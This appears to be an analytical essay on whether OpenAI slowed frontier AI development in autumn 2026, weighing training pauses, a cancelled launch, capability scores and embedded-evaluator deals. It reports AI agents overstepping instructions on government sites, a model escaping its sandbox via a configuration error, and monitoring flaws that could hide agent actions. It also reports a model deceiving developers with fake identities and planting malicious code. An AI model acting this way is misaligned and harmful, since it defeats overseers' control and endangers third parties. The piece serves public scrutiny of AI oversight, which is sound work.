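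## Did OpenAI slow down afterwards?

OpenAI paused its most advanced training in late September and cancelled a launch planned for October. By mid-November it had released a stronger model, and its capability scores had risen faster than the industry's long-run trend. This looks more like a company that pauses to fix problems than one that has chosen a slower pace. However, if OpenAI did choose a slower pace in September, its released models might not show it until 2027.

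### What would count as slowing

If OpenAI had slowed down, it might have postponed training runs, held back finished models, left longer gaps between releases, or released models that scored below the earlier trend on capability tests. Outsiders can see release dates and test released models, but they mostly have to rely on what the company tells them about training runs and unreleased models.

Even an announced pause is hard to interpret, because a delay for safety and one caused by a bad training run would look much the same from outside. OpenAI explained its August delay in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Liu (2026) reports internet users' reactions in Yicai's *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"). Some asked what evidence would let users check that the safety work was finished. Others suspected that AI companies would start citing safety to explain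 training runs that had gone badly.

Released models also reflect decisions the company made months earlier. According to Liu, Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. A capable model released in November is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI decided in September.

Whether a company has slowed down also depends on the baseline. Amodei believed that AI had sped up drastically since the summer, and ABC News quotes him proposing to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If he was right about the acceleration, a company could slow down considerably and still progress faster than the trend of the previous two years. Scores alone therefore can't easily refute a claim to have slowed down, and direct evidence about training is more useful.

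### The September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

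Hours later, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. No government had ordered the pause, and Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

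In October, OpenAI gave a more specific cause. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences, including by barring internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

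OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, so the pause lasted about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it. The public learned of the pause almost immediately, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Politico published its interview with Altman on 4 October, three days after training resumed.

During the six days, the agents found flaws including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. This supports Amodei's view that researchers now have useful things to do with extra time. But finding new flaws within days is also a reason to wonder how many remained when training restarted.

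On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, reported several new vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

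In September, as in August, OpenAI paused after a security problem, and it decided for itself when it was confident enough to continue. Amodei had asked developers to spend adequate time on safety whether or not anything had gone wrong, and for outsiders to confirm that they had.

OpenAI's monitoring may slow it down more than its pauses do. Liu reports that in August the company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied a good deal between tasks. On a fixed computing budget, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of the monitored work. A company that keeps buying computers can make up the difference, but the monitoring keeps using computing power after a six-day pause would have ended.

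### The cancelled launch

Ginzburg's report on the Politico interview links to two stories about OpenAI's safety troubles that autumn. One is headlined, in translation, "The launch was cancelled: OpenAI's new model went too far". The Wall Street Journal had broken that news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the GPT-6 Astra it had released at the start of the month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deception and to overstepping its limits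 in pursuit of a task.

The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than the training pause, because OpenAI gave up something it was about to sell. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a stunt to attract investors, but he was sceptical of that explanation because there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

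Beaumont calls the decision a delay and Jackson says OpenAI scrapped the release. By November there was little difference between the two, because OpenAI had said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the safety failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month. If GPT-6.2 uses that base model, as seems likely, customers waited between two and six weeks longer than planned. That is a modest delay, but holding back a model that failed a safety test until more work was done is a small example of pacing.

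In this example, OpenAI alone set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor had passed. Jackson thinks the company made the right decision, but he finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law does not include that power.

GPT-6 Astra had met OpenAI's bar. On the day the cancellation became public, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to apply to real use. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed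 out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

### Releases and capability scores

OpenAI's flagship releases became slightly less frequent. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which lists the models the group has tested for deception, dates the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July. GPT-6 Astra followed about eight weeks later, and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after that. Had the cancelled model come out in between, the gaps would have been shorter than before. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, though, and companies space releases unevenly even when nothing has gone wrong.

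The best public measure of capability for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In a September data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when it came out on 9 November. Epoch then found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it.

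OpenAI's best public score rose by about five points in ten weeks. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a five-point rise would take more than four months.

| | Points on the index |
|---|---|
| Expected gain in ten weeks at the earlier trend | 2.7 |
| OpenAI's gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | About 5 |
| Progress lost in a six-day pause at the earlier trend | 0.2 |
| Progress lost in a two-week pause at the earlier trend | 0.5 |

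The last two rows show why the index cannot settle whether OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's pauses were far too short to show up in it, so the score is consistent with everything OpenAI said about them. But the score is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's public models were improving more slowly than before. The gain may also slightly overstate OpenAI's progress. When Epoch gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

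Unreleased models are more revealing than released ones because they are closer to what a company can currently do. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. On 26 October, it published a proof, which its models had found on 18 October, of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It also released a refutation that day of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve.

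These results show that a company can hold a model back from the public and still use it. They do not show that OpenAI trained anything faster after 12 September, since it may have trained the models earlier. Proving theorems is fairly harmless, but a company can use the same model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Amodei worried most about that use, which release dates do not reveal.

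### Anthropic by the same test

Anthropic's scores show no more of a slowdown than OpenAI's. Amodei called for slower capability gains on 12 September, and 58 days later his company released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record and which Epoch noted was above the earlier trend. Anthropic also had a powerful unreleased model. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, with no human input.

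None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had committed Anthropic only to letting in evaluators and had said that progress would still seem fast. But he had also argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safety work, and setting a record above the trend fits poorly with that belief. The cancelled OpenAI launch makes it look worse. Jackson had warned in September that Anthropic might want to take advantage of any delay at OpenAI, and six weeks later Anthropic was ahead, though it may have planned its release long before. Either way, holding back alone hurt OpenAI commercially.

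Anthropic's own restraint came later and concerned training. Its 14-day wait and the six-week postponement of its next pretraining run both date from Amodei's second essay, on 30 November. Six weeks is much longer than OpenAI's six days in September, but at the earlier trend, Epoch's index would rise less than two points in that time. Any effect on released models would come in 2027, so nobody could measure it as of 5 December.

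### What the outside assessors may see

Altman's firmest promise on 12 September was to give evaluators employee-like access, matching Anthropic. Anthropic provided this access first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI agents) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

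| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | Not part of the announced restrictions | OpenAI may request it |

The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

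Two of OpenAI's assessors have described their work in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access". They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it, its own alignment or that of its successors. They plan to check whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice it.

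Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task. For six weeks, Transluce staff will work on site and review the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main training, to see how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. This is useful because OpenAI relied on alignment tests when it decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If the tests miss these behaviors, a model that passes them may be no safer than Astra, which failed.

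Neither arrangement is what Altman promised. Employees can usually ask colleagues about topics outside an agreed list, and they do not have to leave after six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion more bluntly, although he praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This looks to him like a retreat from the stronger commitment to the weaker one, and he hopes the pilot leads to full access. That is still possible, since OpenAI calls this a first phase, but it had not fulfilled Altman's pledge that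 "we will do the same" by early December, almost three months after he made it.

Some of the terms are better than the word "pilot" suggests. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds something important, readers may at least learn that there was a gap. OpenAI's protocols also cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period presumably makes an assessor wait before taking a job at OpenAI, which would partly address Karpf's worry that evaluators will be thinking about their next employer.

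The assessors also have an enormous amount of material to examine. Omni, summarising a report in The Guardian, says a person would need more than 60 million years to go through the data in OpenAI's review of its hacking incidents, so the company is using AI to do it. Reuters reports that by late October the review had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In four months, the six assessors can only sample such records or use their own AI tools.

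Apollo Research and Transluce are studying how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. Neither has described a plan to check how fast OpenAI trains new models or whether an announced pause took place, so even complete success would not settle whether OpenAI slowed down. Their work could still help indirectly. If Apollo Research found that training was rewarding subversion and OpenAI continued anyway, the public would have a much better idea of how seriously to take Altman's agreement with Amodei.

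### Doubts among investors and staff

Investors and others close to OpenAI doubted that Altman planned to slow down, according to Omni's summary of a Financial Times report. Malmén linked to the report on the day Politico published its interview, under a label that translates as "Source: There isn't a chance that Altman is planning to brake".

The investors may know Altman well, but they were guessing at his intentions, and investors who want growth have reason to hope that he will not slow down. They had also just seen OpenAI stop training and cancel a launch. Still, the company's finances make their scepticism plausible. Citing foreign press reports, Liu writes that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. In that position, OpenAI can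 afford a week's pause much more easily than a year of slower development.

OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. Public shareholders might have made a long slowdown harder. But companies also often postpone share sales because of disappointing results, so the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed.

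David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI's safety team is harder to explain by self-interest. His open letter in The Atlantic came three weeks after Altman's endorsement, and according to the label on Malmén's link to it, he calls the current direction unacceptable. His main complaint was about trial and error, which a company can use at any speed. Still, the September pause fits his description well. When an agent got out, OpenAI stopped, fixed what it found and started again.

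In its answer to Robinson, OpenAI said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. But seven weeks later, on 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped believing their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

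Axios reported the fears of some employees, and such fears have been common at both companies for years. The reported difficulty in internal tests is more concrete, and it is consistent with what OpenAI had disclosed about agents escaping their restrictions. If the report is right, the companies have already trained models faster than they can secure them. Slower releases would then result from a failure to pace training, so it would be a mistake to count them as pacing.

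OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but this is only a forecast and only about releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Employees of both companies were debating a proposal to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports that point, since OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for it. Reserving models for internal use would also make it harder to tell whether either company had slowed down, because outsiders would have fewer release dates to compare and fewer new models to test.
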